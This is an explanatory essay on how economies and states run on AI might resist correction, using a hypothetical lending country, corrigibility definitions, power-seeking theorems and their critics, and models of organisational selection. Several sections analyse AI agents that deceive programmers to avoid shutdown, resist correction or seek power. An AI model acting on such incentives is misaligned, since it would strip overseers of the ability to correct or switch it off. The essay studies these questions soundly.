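# Resistance to Correction in AI-Rich Societies Without Any Agent That Wants It

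## What it means for a society to resist correction when no one wants it

Resistance to correction is a system's tendency to keep its course, or return to it, when people try to change it. AI safety researchers have mostly studied it in single machines. An AI system with a goal may have reason to stop its makers from switching it off or giving it another goal. A related question is whether an economy or a state could become very hard to reform once companies, courts and ministries run on AI, even if every AI system in it would let its owners change it or switch it off. One form of this worry is gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces them, without any AI seizing power.

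A hypothetical country has forty banks, and each uses an AI system to read loan applications, set interest rates and approve or refuse loans. When a bank stops or retrains its system, the system complies without stalling or hiding anything. After a run of refusals that nobody at the banks can explain, parliament votes by a large majority to require that a human decide every loan. Each bank appoints loan officers, who see the system's recommendation and confirm it with a click. Although no AI system has disobeyed anyone, two years after the law takes effect the same sorts of people get loans on the same terms as before.

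Parliament's vote is a correction, meaning a deliberate change to how a system works, made by people who are entitled to change it and judge that it is going wrong. They may judge badly. Human loan officers have prejudices too, and a country that yielded immediately to every vote would have other problems. So calling the outcome resistance doesn't imply that the law was wise or that anything pushed back on purpose.

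### What corrigible machines leave open

The technical name for the lending systems' docility is corrigibility. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets out four requirements. A corrigible system tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, or at least reports the breakage. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it when it modifies itself or builds new systems, so any system it builds must also be corrigible.

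None of this comes for free, they argued, because staying switched on and keeping one's present goal help with almost any goal (the claim known as instrumental convergence). Their small model makes the incentive exact. An agent acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. If they leave the button alone, the agent collects the value of its ordinary work; if they press, it shuts down and collects a fixed reward *c*. Now give the agent a trick, such as deceiving the programmers, that makes a press less likely at some cost to its work. Let *p* be the chance that nobody presses when the agent behaves normally, *d* the amount by which the trick raises that chance, *k* the cost of the trick, and *v* the value of the agent's work after it has paid that cost. The trick is worth using whenever

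*d* × (*v* − *c*) > *p* × *k*.

The agent resists being switched off if *c* is too low, but if *c* is too high, it has a reason to get itself switched off, perhaps by alarming its programmers. In this toy case, Soares and colleagues could choose a value of *c* that made the agent indifferent to being switched off, but they knew of no design that met all their requirements.

Later work, Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), proves a guarantee for an agent in a formal off-switch game and extends it, with a bounded chance of failure, to agents that spawn other agents. Even if engineers eventually made all forty lending systems fully corrigible, Parliament would still have a problem.

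Whether a society resists correction depends partly on whose corrections count. The 2015 definition of corrigibility refers to programmers. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) refers to "authorised humans" and points out that an agent usually has several parties with a claim on its behaviour (developer, deploying organisation, operator, end user) whose interests may conflict. In the lending country, the bank controls the system directly, while parliament can only order the bank to instruct it. A corrigible system will do as the bank asks, and the bank may ask for a summary so tidy that the officer can confirm it in four seconds. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), which constructs corrigible versions of nearly any goal, concedes that whoever controls the channels for updating a corrigible AI can also turn it from a broadly beneficial goal towards one that serves limited private interests.

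Corrigibility covers an agent and whatever that agent builds, but not the systems that other organizations run. If one bank switches off its lending system and its customers leave, a neighbouring bank's equally corrigible system makes the loans.

A working off switch is also of little use when people depend too heavily on a system to turn it off. In a country where lending has been automated for ten years and few people still know how to judge a loan, any bank could turn its system off, but it would have to stop lending the next day.

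*Alignment as Institutional Design* (Chai, 2026) describes a similar trap inside a single AI made of competing modules. The modules can settle into a state where none gains by behaving differently, even though the result is bad by human standards. Chai took the idea from the economics of institutions, so it applies readily to banks, where one bank loses if it does otherwise while the other thirty-nine click through.

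Corrigible parts still help, because if an authority ever gained access to all forty sets of controls and had trained people ready to take over, no machine would resist.

### Four meanings of "no one wants it"

The details so far don't establish why the law changed so little. The lending story has at least four versions, and "no one wants it" means something different in each.

In the purest case, nobody has any preference about the law. For historical reasons, some banks give an officer an hour for each application and others give a minute. The quick banks answer sooner and lend more cheaply, so borrowers gradually move to them, and the slow banks shrink or close. This selection undoes the law by changing the make-up of the banking sector, and an inquiry would find nobody to blame.

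In another version, the reform fails because of things people want. Executives want this year's profit, officers want to keep their jobs, and the software vendor wants its contract renewed. A manager who cuts review time to meet a target may never have thought about parliament and blocks the reform only as a by-product, whereas a banking association that lobbies to postpone enforcement blocks it deliberately, as a means to its own ends. *The Limits of Organizational Change*, a book on why organisations resist reform, adds motives that are easier to sympathise with. Besides those who protect an advantage, some resisters fear for the quality of a service they treasure, and some resent bearing the costs of change. In this version, people may strongly want to block the correction, so "no one wants it" is true only of the AI systems.

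A correction can also fail when most people want it, because the procedure for deciding does not deliver it. Suppose parliament's law needs detailed rules before anyone can enforce it, and three equal parties all favour human lending but disagree about its form. Officers could decide every loan, only refusals, or only large loans. The first party ranks the options in that order. The second prefers refusals, then large loans, then every loan, and the third prefers large loans, then every loan, then refusals. Whichever version is proposed, two of the three parties prefer another and vote to replace it. Condorcet described such voting cycles in the eighteenth century. The parties never settle on rules, so the banks carry on as before, although no party fully supports this.

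The remaining version denies the premise by suggesting that a group may want the resistance even if no individual does. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have argued that some organised groups are agents in their own right. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List 2021) gives three conditions for an intentional agent: it represents how things are, has preferences about how they should be, and can act on those representations in pursuit of what it prefers. The case for counting firms, courts and states as such agents is that their goals help explain what they do. Economists explain a firm's behaviour by treating it as pursuing profit, and students of international relations treat states as strategic players. List argues that if a good explanation has to refer to a group's goals, we have a provisional reason to think the group has them. A group can be an agent even while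 its members fight over its direction.

List does not count the pedestrians who happen to be on a street as an agent, nor workers on strike, nor villagers who cooperate to provide a public good. In those cases only the individuals act, however well they coordinate. By this standard, a single bank in the lending country is probably an agent, and the state may be one. The forty competing banks, with their customers, vendors and supervisors, look more like the people on the street. If selection or local ends already account for what happened to the law, the explanation does not need a goal that belongs to the whole.

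This is less secure than it sounds, because List also presents, alongside these conditions, a test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Under that test, anything we can usefully and extensively predict by treating it as an agent is an agent. A society that defeated reform after reform, each time by a different route, might begin to pass. Its resistance would then be evidence of agency, and we would describe it as a group that wants something, or as a mechanism that merely behaves as if it does, depending on which description better predicted the next defeat.

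### Correctability as a property of institutions

If corrigible machines are not enough to keep a society open to correction, it would help to have a definition of corrigibility that also applies to the institutions around them. Writers have started to use the word this way. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) treats the dictator of the Roman republic and modern emergency powers as historical models of corrigible authority, and notes that even these tended to expand and become normal when any of the conditions that stabilised them weakened. On that account, whether an office is corrigible depends heavily on the conditions around it.

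The most developed attempt is Tran's (2026) *Who Can Change Course?*, a review of 72 works on digital sovereignty, innovation and the governance of technology. One of the two concepts it proposes is authoritative corrigibility, an institution's capacity to connect a substantiated challenge to a decision that can change practice. This requires a way to record the evidence, access to a responsible authority, a reasoned response that others can review, and the practical power to carry out that response. An advisory panel lacks this capacity if its findings never reach the people who control the contracts. An authority that hears the challenge and keeps the system may still qualify, provided that it documents its reasons and the decision stays open to revision.

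Retained option value is the practical ability an institution still has to change course after it has committed resources. It might be able to switch suppliers, return to a simpler process, or end an application while keeping the service running. Tran treats a tested migration, a funded continuity plan and retained expertise as stronger evidence of this ability than a list of alternative vendors or a termination clause. Keeping options open costs money and may make a service less efficient in the short run.

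Two hypothetical hospitals show how the concepts differ. At the first, an oversight committee can order the hospital to suspend an AI system, but the hospital has no safe way to operate without it. At the second, changing systems would be technically easy, but no responsible body has to consider a substantiated complaint. The lending country resembles the first hospital because Parliament heard the complaints and acted on them, but the country lacked people who could lend.

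Tran measures neither concept. The review's national indicators count researchers, patents and broadband lines, and its comparison of the United States, China and France has much fuller evidence on resources and formal arrangements than on the path from a challenge to a completed correction. Tran selected the 72 works by judgement and kept no full record of the search, so the two concepts are best read as a proposal about what to look for.

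Chai offers a shorter test, again for modules inside an AI. A correctable system lets its overseers see its present state, gives a detectable signal when it drifts, and moves in the intended direction when they adjust it. A system that stays rigid or swings wildly fails. Retained option value would be useless if overseers never noticed the drift. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that the gravest AI failure may be the erosion of the ways people and institutions detect, contest and correct error. In their account, some failures cause harm directly and also weaken whatever would have caught them.

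One mechanism Kasneci and Kasneci describe closely fits the lending country. Each satisfactory recommendation makes an officer a little readier to accept the next, and severe mistakes may be too rare to reduce that trust. The officer ends up formally in charge but without the time, evidence or authority to judge independently, which Kasneci and Kasneci call "fictional human oversight." A high approval rate alone doesn't show that this has happened, since officers would also approve nearly everything if the system were very good. A better check is to plant wrong recommendations among the real ones and count how many the officers catch. Kasneci and Kasneci present their paper as a perspective piece and don't estimate how common any of this is.

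### Three questions for the evidence

Minutes, lobbying records and budgets can show which people or organisations, if any, wanted to resist a reform. This distinguishes a reform that somebody blocked from one that failed because of selection or a voting procedure. The distinction also affects the remedy, because reformers can outvote or buy off a lobby but cannot negotiate with selection.

One test is whether the resistance would survive the replacement of any one actor. If lending goes on as before when the largest bank gets a new chief executive or software vendor, or when a new minister takes charge of the law, the cause lies in the arrangement. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, uses the term "robust agent-agnostic processes" for social processes that tend to play out whichever actors carry out their steps. But this durability does not rule out a group agent, because a corporation also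 outlasts its managers.

Resistance to correction may be mere inertia, or it may grow as the pressure for correction grows. Donald Schön, in a 1970 Reith lecture quoted by Papers in Systems (2024), a discussion series, described social systems as a social structure, a technology and a theory "locked into one another", where the theory is whatever beliefs make people in the system act as they do. These connections could slow any reform without anyone acting to strengthen them. If the lending country had only this kind of inertia, doubling the fines should increase human lending, though slowly. If the banks instead responded by doubling their lobbying, and human lending stayed where it was, the resistance would be growing with the pressure.

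The agent in the shutdown model belongs in the same category as the lobbying banks. When nobody is going to press the button, *p* is 1, so the trick cannot raise it and the agent has no reason to give up anything for it. As a press becomes likelier, *p* falls, *d* has more room to rise, and the agent will give up more to prevent the press. We would therefore expect something that wants to stay as it is to resist more as the threat grows, but resistance that grows this way doesn't prove that anything wants to stay as it is. Suppose that parliament, disappointed, demands two hours of human review for each loan instead of the one it had expected, and checks only the paperwork. The banks that obey become even slower and lose customers faster to the banks that just click through the review. More pressure from parliament then makes selection remove the compliant banks faster, without anyone in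 the country having to want that.

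## Theorems about power-seeking agents, and whether they apply to societies

The shutdown model describes one agent with one goal, and a programmer who dislikes the result can change its numbers. Instrumental convergence, the claim behind that model, is broader and covers almost any goal. If it follows from how choices lead to outcomes, rather than from anything specific to machines, it might also hold for a country, where votes, prices and laws also lead to outcomes.

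### Instrumental convergence

In 2008 the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that a chess-playing robot would resist attempts to turn it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, unless its designers took special precautions. It would do these things because it had a goal and was good at pursuing it, even though nobody had programmed it to do them. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, reports that Omohundro's list of "drives" includes self-improvement, self-protection, the efficient use of resources, and preserving one's utility function, meaning the scores that an agent gives to outcomes. Omohundro called the drives "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted."

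The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea and gave it its standard form in 2012. He argued that certain means would raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His examples were self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better cognition, better technology and more resources.

Both arguments are informal. "A wide range of goals" could mean nearly all goals or just a great many, and nobody can check the claim without a way to count goals.

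### Power as an average over goals

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019, usually cited by its 2021 conference date) uses Markov decision processes, a standard model of choice over time. Each process has a finite set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that an action leads to any given next state. A reward function assigns a number to every state. A policy picks an action in each state, and an optimal policy collects the most reward, with future rewards multiplied by a factor γ for each step of delay. When γ is near 0, only the next step matters, and when γ is near 1, the distant future matters almost as much.

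They define the power of a state *s* by asking how well an agent that starts there could do, on average, if we drew its reward function at random:

POWER(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [*V*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V* is the most the agent can collect from *s* onwards under a given reward function. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for *s* itself, and the factor in front turns a total over time into an average per step. Power in this sense is greater when the agent has more to choose from. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent in a dead end has a power of 1/2. If it can settle in whichever of two states is better, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. With three states to choose from, it is 3/4.

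These figures depend on how we draw the rewards. If we knew the agent was rewarded only for being off, the off state would have the most power by this definition. Turner and colleagues therefore looked for a claim that would hold whatever we initially believed about the rewards, and they found one based on symmetry.

Suppose an agent in a forked corridor can go left, to one room where it can settle, or right, to two such rooms, and can never go back. If a reward function makes the left room best, swapping that room's reward with that of a fixed right-hand room makes going right best. Different reward functions remain different after this swap, so among all the ways of shuffling a given set of rewards, at least as many favour right as left. In this corridor, the ratio is two to one. Turner and colleagues compare this to an election in which every shuffle has one vote and the side with more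 options cannot lose.

Models of this kind often represent shutdown as an "off" state that leads only to itself. Turner and colleagues prove that, for agents that maximise their long-run average reward, at least half of the shuffles make it optimal to settle somewhere other than a given state, provided there is somewhere else to settle. Since an agent can never leave the off state, it can only settle elsewhere if it never enters that state. The share of shuffles that favour settling elsewhere can be much larger than half. If an agent could settle in any of a thousand states, one of which was off, then off would be the best choice in only one shuffle out of a thousand.

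The theorems cover agents that act optimally in a finite world they can observe completely. Turner and colleagues also acknowledge that when they say "most", they count every shuffle equally, although designers try to choose good rewards and some shuffles may be far more likely than others. An agent can keep its own options open without reducing those of other agents, and Turner and colleagues do not yet know when seeking power in this sense takes power away from others.

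### Retargetable decisions

Optimal behaviour is a strong assumption, and it would be unrealistic for a society. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) removed it in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. Their example is the video game Pac-Man, simplified to three possible endings: the player runs into a nearby ghost and dies, reaches a cherry, or reaches an apple. An agent gives these endings utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in one of six possible orders.

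| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

An agent that picks the best ending dies in two of the six cases. Swapping the ghost's utility with the cherry's or the apple's turns each of those cases into one in which the agent lives. With utilities listed in the order ghost, cherry, apple, the swaps turn (10, 5, 0) into (5, 10, 0) and (0, 5, 10), and (10, 0, 5) into (0, 10, 5) and (5, 0, 10). All four results differ, so the agent lives in twice as many cases as it dies.

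Turner and Tadepalli then replace the agent with any rule that takes a parameter θ and returns the probability of an outcome in a given set. In Pac-Man, θ is the utility function, the smaller set *A* contains only the ghost, and the larger set *B* contains the two fruits. The orbit of θ is everything we can get by shuffling it, here the six rows of the table.

The decision rule need not be sensible. An agent that seeks the worst ending also dies in only two rows out of six. An agent that picks at random among endings worth at least 3 never favours the ghost, favours the fruits in two rows and is evenly split in the other four. Another of the paper's rules takes a parameter from 1 to 6 and picks the ghost only if it is 1. This rule has no goal, but it still ends in *B* for five of the six parameters.

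These rules are all retargetable, which means that we can move the outcome from *A* to *B* by rearranging the parameter. More exactly, a rule is *n*-retargetable from *A* to *B* if, for every θ, there are *n* shuffles that meet three conditions on the members of θ's orbit at which the rule favours *A*. Each shuffle must turn every such member into a parameter at which the rule favours *B*. The new parameter must be one that the rule accepts. Two different shuffles must never produce the same parameter, even if they start from different members.

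Theorem 3.6 states that if a rule is *n*-retargetable from *A* to *B*, then in every orbit the parameters that favour *B* outnumber those that favour *A* by at least *n* to one. Suppose *k* members of an orbit favour *A*. Applying the first shuffle to them gives *k* different parameters that favour *B*, because a shuffle never sends two parameters to the same place. Each further shuffle gives another *k*, and the last condition guarantees that different shuffles never give the same parameter. The *n* shuffles therefore give *n* × *k* parameters that favour *B*. In Pac-Man, *k* and *n* are both 2, which gives the four surviving rows. Some parameters may favour neither set, but at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of every orbit either favours *B* or is evenly split.

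The theorem compares a larger set with a smaller one, and its proof does not involve power. Turner and Tadepalli connect it to power by interpretation. Pac-Man can reach a fruit only if he stays alive, so a rule that tends towards the larger set tends to keep him alive with more options open to him. Turner and Tadepalli also show that the *n*-to-one result holds for any rule whose choice depends only on the expected utility of each option, provided that *B* contains *n* relabelled copies of *A* that fit the choice as a whole.

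Some rules are not retargetable. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with few rewards and many deadly traps, the 2015 learning algorithm DQN never leaves the first room, whatever value one assigns to the treasures elsewhere, so it is not retargetable away from that room. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores far better, probably is. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will generally be more retargetable, since a useful method can train an agent for many different tasks, and that the agents they produce will therefore tend more strongly to seek power.

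### What the critics dispute

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that Bostrom moves too quickly from goal realisation, the claim that certain means would help with a wide range of goals, to goal pursuit, the claim that a wide range of agents will probably pursue those means. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the rule of law and other people. Arguments for an AI catastrophe also require what he calls catastrophic goal pursuit, in which agents pursue power so far that humanity permanently loses control if they succeed. He finds no good argument for this in the theorems.

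He also objects that the 2021 theorems are about avoiding shutdown, not seeking to disempower people. An agent with more power in the theorems' sense is better able to achieve its goals, which might be to help humanity or save the whales. Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that seeking such power leads to hoarding resources at other agents' expense. The objection seems to work against predictions of catastrophe, but it matters less for correction, because an agent that refuses to be switched off resists correction even if it never tries to take over anything.

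His Dreamland example replaces the off state with a large network of harmless states, in each of which the agent does something like count sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a relabelled copy of everything the other rooms offer, and by the theorem most shuffles favour going there. If we accept this, we can make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. If we reply that a sensible agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, we give up the counting of states that the argument about shutdown depended on.

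A defender might answer that we should count the results an agent can bring about in the outside world. Dreamland and shutdown each leave it with only one such result, so most goals about the outside world would favour avoiding both. This preserves the conclusion, but it adds an assumption about what the agent's goals concern that the theorem doesn't make.

Thorstad also doubts that shuffles tell us much about any real agent. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a person who would rather rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have been that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the list increases the number of shuffles in which he commits a crime, but doesn't make him any more dangerous. An earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), makes the related objection that the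 theorems describe what would happen if nobody exercised any judgement, when we want to know what will happen given the choices people make in building these systems. Turner and colleagues had conceded that designers try to specify good rewards, but answered that bad ones may still be hard to avoid. Counting shuffles can't settle how hard, because that depends on how the systems are trained.

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow starts from agents with randomly selected desires and asks which choices those desires make more likely. He finds biases towards keeping one's present desires, towards choices that leave more choices for later and, in Thorstad's summary, towards leaving less to chance, but no bias towards self-preservation. Clark quotes Gallow's conclusion that we should not give "better than even odds" to such an agent promoting its own survival. This is in tension with the shutdown results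 and shows how much the conclusions depend on how one models ignorance about goals. Clark replies that there is no need to count over goals for an agent that regards its goal as settled, because an early shutdown by definition sets back a goal that takes time to achieve. But Clark concedes that we cannot predict behaviour from the direction of an incentive without knowing its size.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, offers a partial defence. His agent faces a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of finitely many outcomes. To represent ignorance about the agent's goal, he draws its utility function from a distribution that favours no outcome in advance and rules out no utility function, except that it almost never produces one that scores every outcome the same. One position gives the agent more power than another if it lets the agent bring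 about every lottery (a set of probabilities for the outcomes) available in the other, plus some more. Given the choice, an agent with a random utility function is more likely to take the more powerful position. It will almost certainly do so if the extra lotteries extend the old ones in every direction, as they might when an agent gains money or computing power. Survival roughly fits this definition of power, since a living agent can usually get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing.

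Gallow had warned that if we define power as the ability to pursue our ends without giving anything up, then power is useful by definition. Tarsney admits that his results are elementary and that real choices seldom meet their conditions, because most actions open some possibilities and close others. He also proves that no measure of power can both rank every pair of positions and reliably predict what random agents will do.

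Suppose an agent must choose between two paths, and there are four possible outcomes. On the first path, it can rule out one outcome of its choice, and the other three become equally likely. On the second, it can raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2, which leaves each of the others at 1/6. An agent that is happy with every outcome except one takes the first path, because a good result is then certain, while the second path gives it only a 5/6 chance. An agent that cares about only one outcome takes the second path, because it gives that outcome a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. We therefore need to know which kind of agent it is to predict its choice.

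Tarsney concludes that the thesis contains some truth but may be of limited use for prediction. It is more informative about an agent with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power. It implies relatively little about an agent in a world of many powers, where seeking more power is risky and means giving up other things the agent wants. Forty competing banks are much closer to the second situation.

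### Choosing a parameter for a country

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022), a doctoral dissertation that contains both sets of theorems, opens with two imagined futures. In the first, ever smaller firms use machine learning to compete for people's attention and money, until the world is full of thousands of narrow systems that are difficult or impossible to uproot. In the second, highly intelligent agents collude and take resources from humans. Turner considers both stories implausibly specific, and writes that in each, humanity has effectively lost control. The theorems concern agents like those in the second story, and from them he infers that an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction." The first story is closer to the lending country, but no theorem supports it.

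The 2022 theorem might still fill the gap, since it requires only a function from parameters to outcomes. A country is such a function if we can say what goes in and what comes out, and it needs no mind or plan, any more than the rule that reads a number from 1 to 6. (Applying the theorem to the lending country is original analysis, not a result from any of these papers.)

Citizens' preferences are the natural choice of parameter. The lending country can end up in four ways: officers decide every loan, or only refusals, or only large loans, or they click through whatever the system recommends. Utilities of 10, 5, 2 and 0, representing how much citizens like each outcome, can be assigned to these four in 24 ways. If the country always adopts the outcome citizens like best, it ends up with clicking through in 6 of the 24 and some form of human lending in the other 18. The country is therefore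 3-retargetable from clicking through to human lending, and the theorem gives a three-to-one result in favour of reform.

So a country that responds to its citizens is unlike the agent that fights its off switch. Suppose parliament can sign either a permanent contract for click-through lending or a renewable one that leaves the three human arrangements open. For the same reason as before, three-quarters of the possible preferences favour the renewable contract. Such a country tends to seek its own freedom to change course, which is close to what Tran calls retained option value. It might well resist a vendor or a foreign power that tried to take that freedom away, but it would not come into conflict with its own citizens, because the parameter changes when their wishes do. An agent's goal stays as its programmers set it, so the agent can come into conflict with them when their wishes change.

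To put citizens in the programmers' position, we need a parameter that citizens do not supply, such as the criterion by which banks survive. Let θ give each way of lending a score, and suppose that the banks with the highest-scoring way drive out the others, so that selection plays the role of a goal. This is closer to the worry about AI-run economies, but the theorem still fits badly.

The shuffles have to produce criteria that could exist. Borrowers might come to value thoroughness over speed, but no change in their tastes would make an hour of an officer's time cheaper than a minute. Restricting θ to feasible criteria rules out many of the swaps in the proof, so the three-to-one ratio may no longer hold.

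Selection of this kind also lacks foresight. Borrowers who move to a quicker bank this month are not considering what the country will be able to do in ten years. In the 2021 model, an agent with γ = 0 looks only at the next state. If rewards are independent and have the same distribution everywhere, it is as likely to prefer a door with few rooms behind it as a door with many. Turner and Tadepalli likewise say that their result seems less concerning when a rule is retargetable over immediate actions rather than final outcomes.

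Even if neither problem arose, we would learn only which way of lending prevails under most criteria. If parliament taxed every loan that an officer approved in under ten minutes, and the banks changed how they lend in response, that would show that the country is retargetable and also that parliament can correct it.

### Who draws up the list, and what "most" means

The three-to-one ratio depends on how someone chose to list the four outcomes. A software engineer might object that "clicking through" covers thirty different arrangements, since there are three vendors and each offers ten settings for how much risk to accept. Counting these separately, as with the sheep in the Dreamland example, gives 33 outcomes, thirty of them automated. If the country still adopts whatever citizens like best, automated lending now wins by ten to one, even though nothing has changed in any bank.

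We can at least try to find out which differences an AI agent's goal responds to, but a country has no single point of view that settles which differences matter. The vendors distinguish thirty automated systems, while a borrower may care only whether someone with the authority to approve her application read it. Either way of dividing up outcomes might be right for some purpose, but the theorem gives opposite results for the two, so we can't use it to determine which way the country tends until someone decides what counts as a separate outcome.

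The word "most" is also a problem. In the theorem it means most members of an orbit, with each shuffle counting once. But citizens' preferences are not drawn at random. In the lending country, a large majority in parliament voted for human decisions, so we know roughly where θ lies, and what the country would do under the other 23 orders is irrelevant. Thorstad's point about the old lady applies more strongly here than to AI, because people can be asked what they want. "Most" could instead mean most actual countries that automate their lending. It would be useful to know what happens in most of those countries, but we would have to count them to find out.

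### A country that always gives the same answer

A more serious difficulty than these arises when we apply the theorem to the case that prompted the question. In the lending country, clicking through prevails no matter what citizens want, so the outcome no longer depends on θ.

Turner and Tadepalli discuss two rules of this kind. The first ignores its parameter and picks an ending at random, so Pac-Man is always more likely to reach a fruit than to reach the ghost. They call this rule trivially retargetable. No parameter favours the smaller set, so the definition never requires a shuffle and the rule meets it automatically. The second rule, which they call stubborn, always goes to the ghost. It is not retargetable, because no shuffle changes where it goes.

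With four outcomes on the list, the lending country is the stubborn rule. It always ends up clicking through, which is the smaller set, so the theorem does not apply. With 33 outcomes on the list, the same country always ends up in the larger set, so it meets the definition vacuously and counts as *n*-retargetable for any *n*. The theorem then correctly implies that the country ends up with automated lending under most preferences. But to establish that the definition held, we had to check that this happens under all preferences, which is what we wanted to explain.

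An outcome that ignores what citizens want must fall in either the set we called larger or the one we called smaller. If it falls in the larger set, the theorem only restates what we assumed, and if it falls in the smaller set, the theorem gives no result. The theorem adds something only where changing the parameter would change the outcome, which means in countries that still respond to their citizens. So as far as this theorem goes, the likeness between an unresponsive society and a power-seeking agent is only verbal, even though a society meets the theorem's formal requirements exactly.

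DQN's failure in *Montezuma's Revenge* is the better comparison. DQN stays in the first room whatever the rewards, because it explores too little to find the way out. We learn this by studying the algorithm, since the number of rooms in the temple doesn't explain the failure.

The voting cycle described earlier can make a country stubborn in much the same way. Suppose banks carry on clicking through unless one option beats every other in a majority vote. The three parties rank the three forms of human lending in a cycle and all put clicking through last, so no option beats every other and clicking through survives. The same happens if the four options swap places in the same way in every party's ranking. Whichever three end up on top form a cycle, and the fourth loses to all of them, so there is still no winner. Clicking through therefore survives all 24 possible arrangements, including those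 in which every party ranks it last. If the three parties shared a single ranking, the same parliament would adopt their favourite at once, and the country would respond to its citizens as the theorem requires. The two countries respond differently because of how their parties disagree and how the voting rule handles that disagreement.

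## Mathematical models of selection among firms and institutions

Selection among banks can keep the lending country on its course without any voting cycle. Once the slow banks have closed, a visitor will find hardly anyone reviewing loans. The banking sector will look as though it has defended its habits, but only because the banks that behaved differently are gone.

Biologists have an equation for change through selection, and sociologists have used similar reasoning to explain why so many organisations are hard to reform.

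### The Price equation

In 1970 the population geneticist George Price published an equation for how the average of a trait changes in a population. Let *z* be a firm's score on some trait, such as how hard it is to reorganise, and let *w* be its fitness, meaning the number of firms it contributes to the next period. A firm that founds no others has a fitness of 1 if it survives and 0 if it closes. Price's equation is

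Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w* × Δ*z*)/*w̄*.

The left side is the change in the average score from one period to the next. Cov(*w*, *z*) is the covariance of fitness and the trait. It is positive if firms with high scores tend to survive more often than firms with low scores, negative if they tend to survive less often, and zero if survival is unrelated to the score. Dividing by *w̄*, the average fitness, adjusts for changes in the population's size. In the last term, Δ*z* is the change in a firm's own score, and E is the average over all firms. Multiplying by *w* leaves out the firms that close, because their changes are lost when they close.

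The average can therefore change because some members survive better than others, or because the members themselves change. A minister who persuades banks to reform affects the average through the last term. Suppose some banks adopt proper human review each year, but banks with proper review also close more often. If the two effects are equal, the average does not change, and the minister may well think the banks are resisting reform.

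The equation is an accounting identity, so it holds for any population we can count. It would hold whether or not organisations that are hard to reform survive better, so we need a theory of organisations to find out if they do.

### Why rigid organisations might outlast flexible ones

In 1984, the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued that structural inertia, an organisation's persistent resistance to changes in its basic structure, results from selection. They defined basic structure as an organisation's goals, forms of authority, core technology and marketing strategy.

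Singh and Lumsden (1990), in *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology*, summarise the argument that selection in modern societies favours organisations that are reliable and can account for what they do. According to this argument, a reliable organisation must be able to reproduce its structure from day to day, so that its procedures work the same way whoever is on duty. It acquires this ability as staff learn their roles, newcomers pick up the culture, outsiders come to accept the organisation, and other firms build their own arrangements around it. These same processes also make the structure hard to change. Since organisations get better at reproducing their structure as they age, older ones should be more inert and less likely to die.

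In this account, rigidity can arise without anyone preferring it. Borrowers want their bank to treat applications the same way from one day to the next, and a bank that can do this will probably also take years to reorganise.

In *The evolution of inertia*, Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll (2004) turned the idea into a set of theorems. The main one is that median inertia rises over time in a closed population (one that no new organisation joins).

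The theorems build on an earlier account of why change is dangerous for an organisation. When one department changes how it works, the departments that deal with it have to change too, and the changes cascade. Meanwhile the organisation spends time reorganising that it could have spent on its business. In *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change Revisited I* (2002), the same three sociologists derived that an organisation's risk of dying rises with the time it has spent reorganising.

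A simplified version of the argument needs three assumptions: firms differ in inertia, each firm's inertia stays constant, and more inert firms die less often because they start fewer reorganisations. Firms below the initial median inertia therefore die faster than those above it, so after a while more than half of the survivors are above that level and the median has risen.

Hannan and colleagues also prove that selection for inertia grows stronger with intricacy, roughly how densely the parts of an organisation depend on one another, and with structural opacity, roughly how hard it is for people inside to see those dependencies. This is because managers have limited foresight. A manager who can't see that changing a bank's loan department would disrupt twelve others goes ahead with a change they might otherwise have avoided, and the bank may not survive the disruption. An inert bank avoids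 this risk because it never starts the change. They also prove that selection for inertia weakens with cultural asperity, a measure of how restrictive an organisation's culture is about which structures are acceptable.

### A hundred firms

An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Of 100 firms, 50 are inert and close at a rate of 5% per period. The other 50 are flexible, reorganise often, and close at a rate of 10% per period. No new firms appear, and no firm changes type.

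After one period, 47.5 inert firms and 45 flexible ones remain on average. To apply the Price equation, let *z* be 1 for an inert firm and 0 for a flexible one. The covariance between fitness and *z* is 0.0125 and the average fitness is 0.925, so the inert share rises by 0.0125/0.925, or about 1.4 percentage points. The last term of the equation is zero because no firm changes. After ten periods about 30 inert firms and 17 flexible ones remain, so inert firms make up 63% of the survivors.

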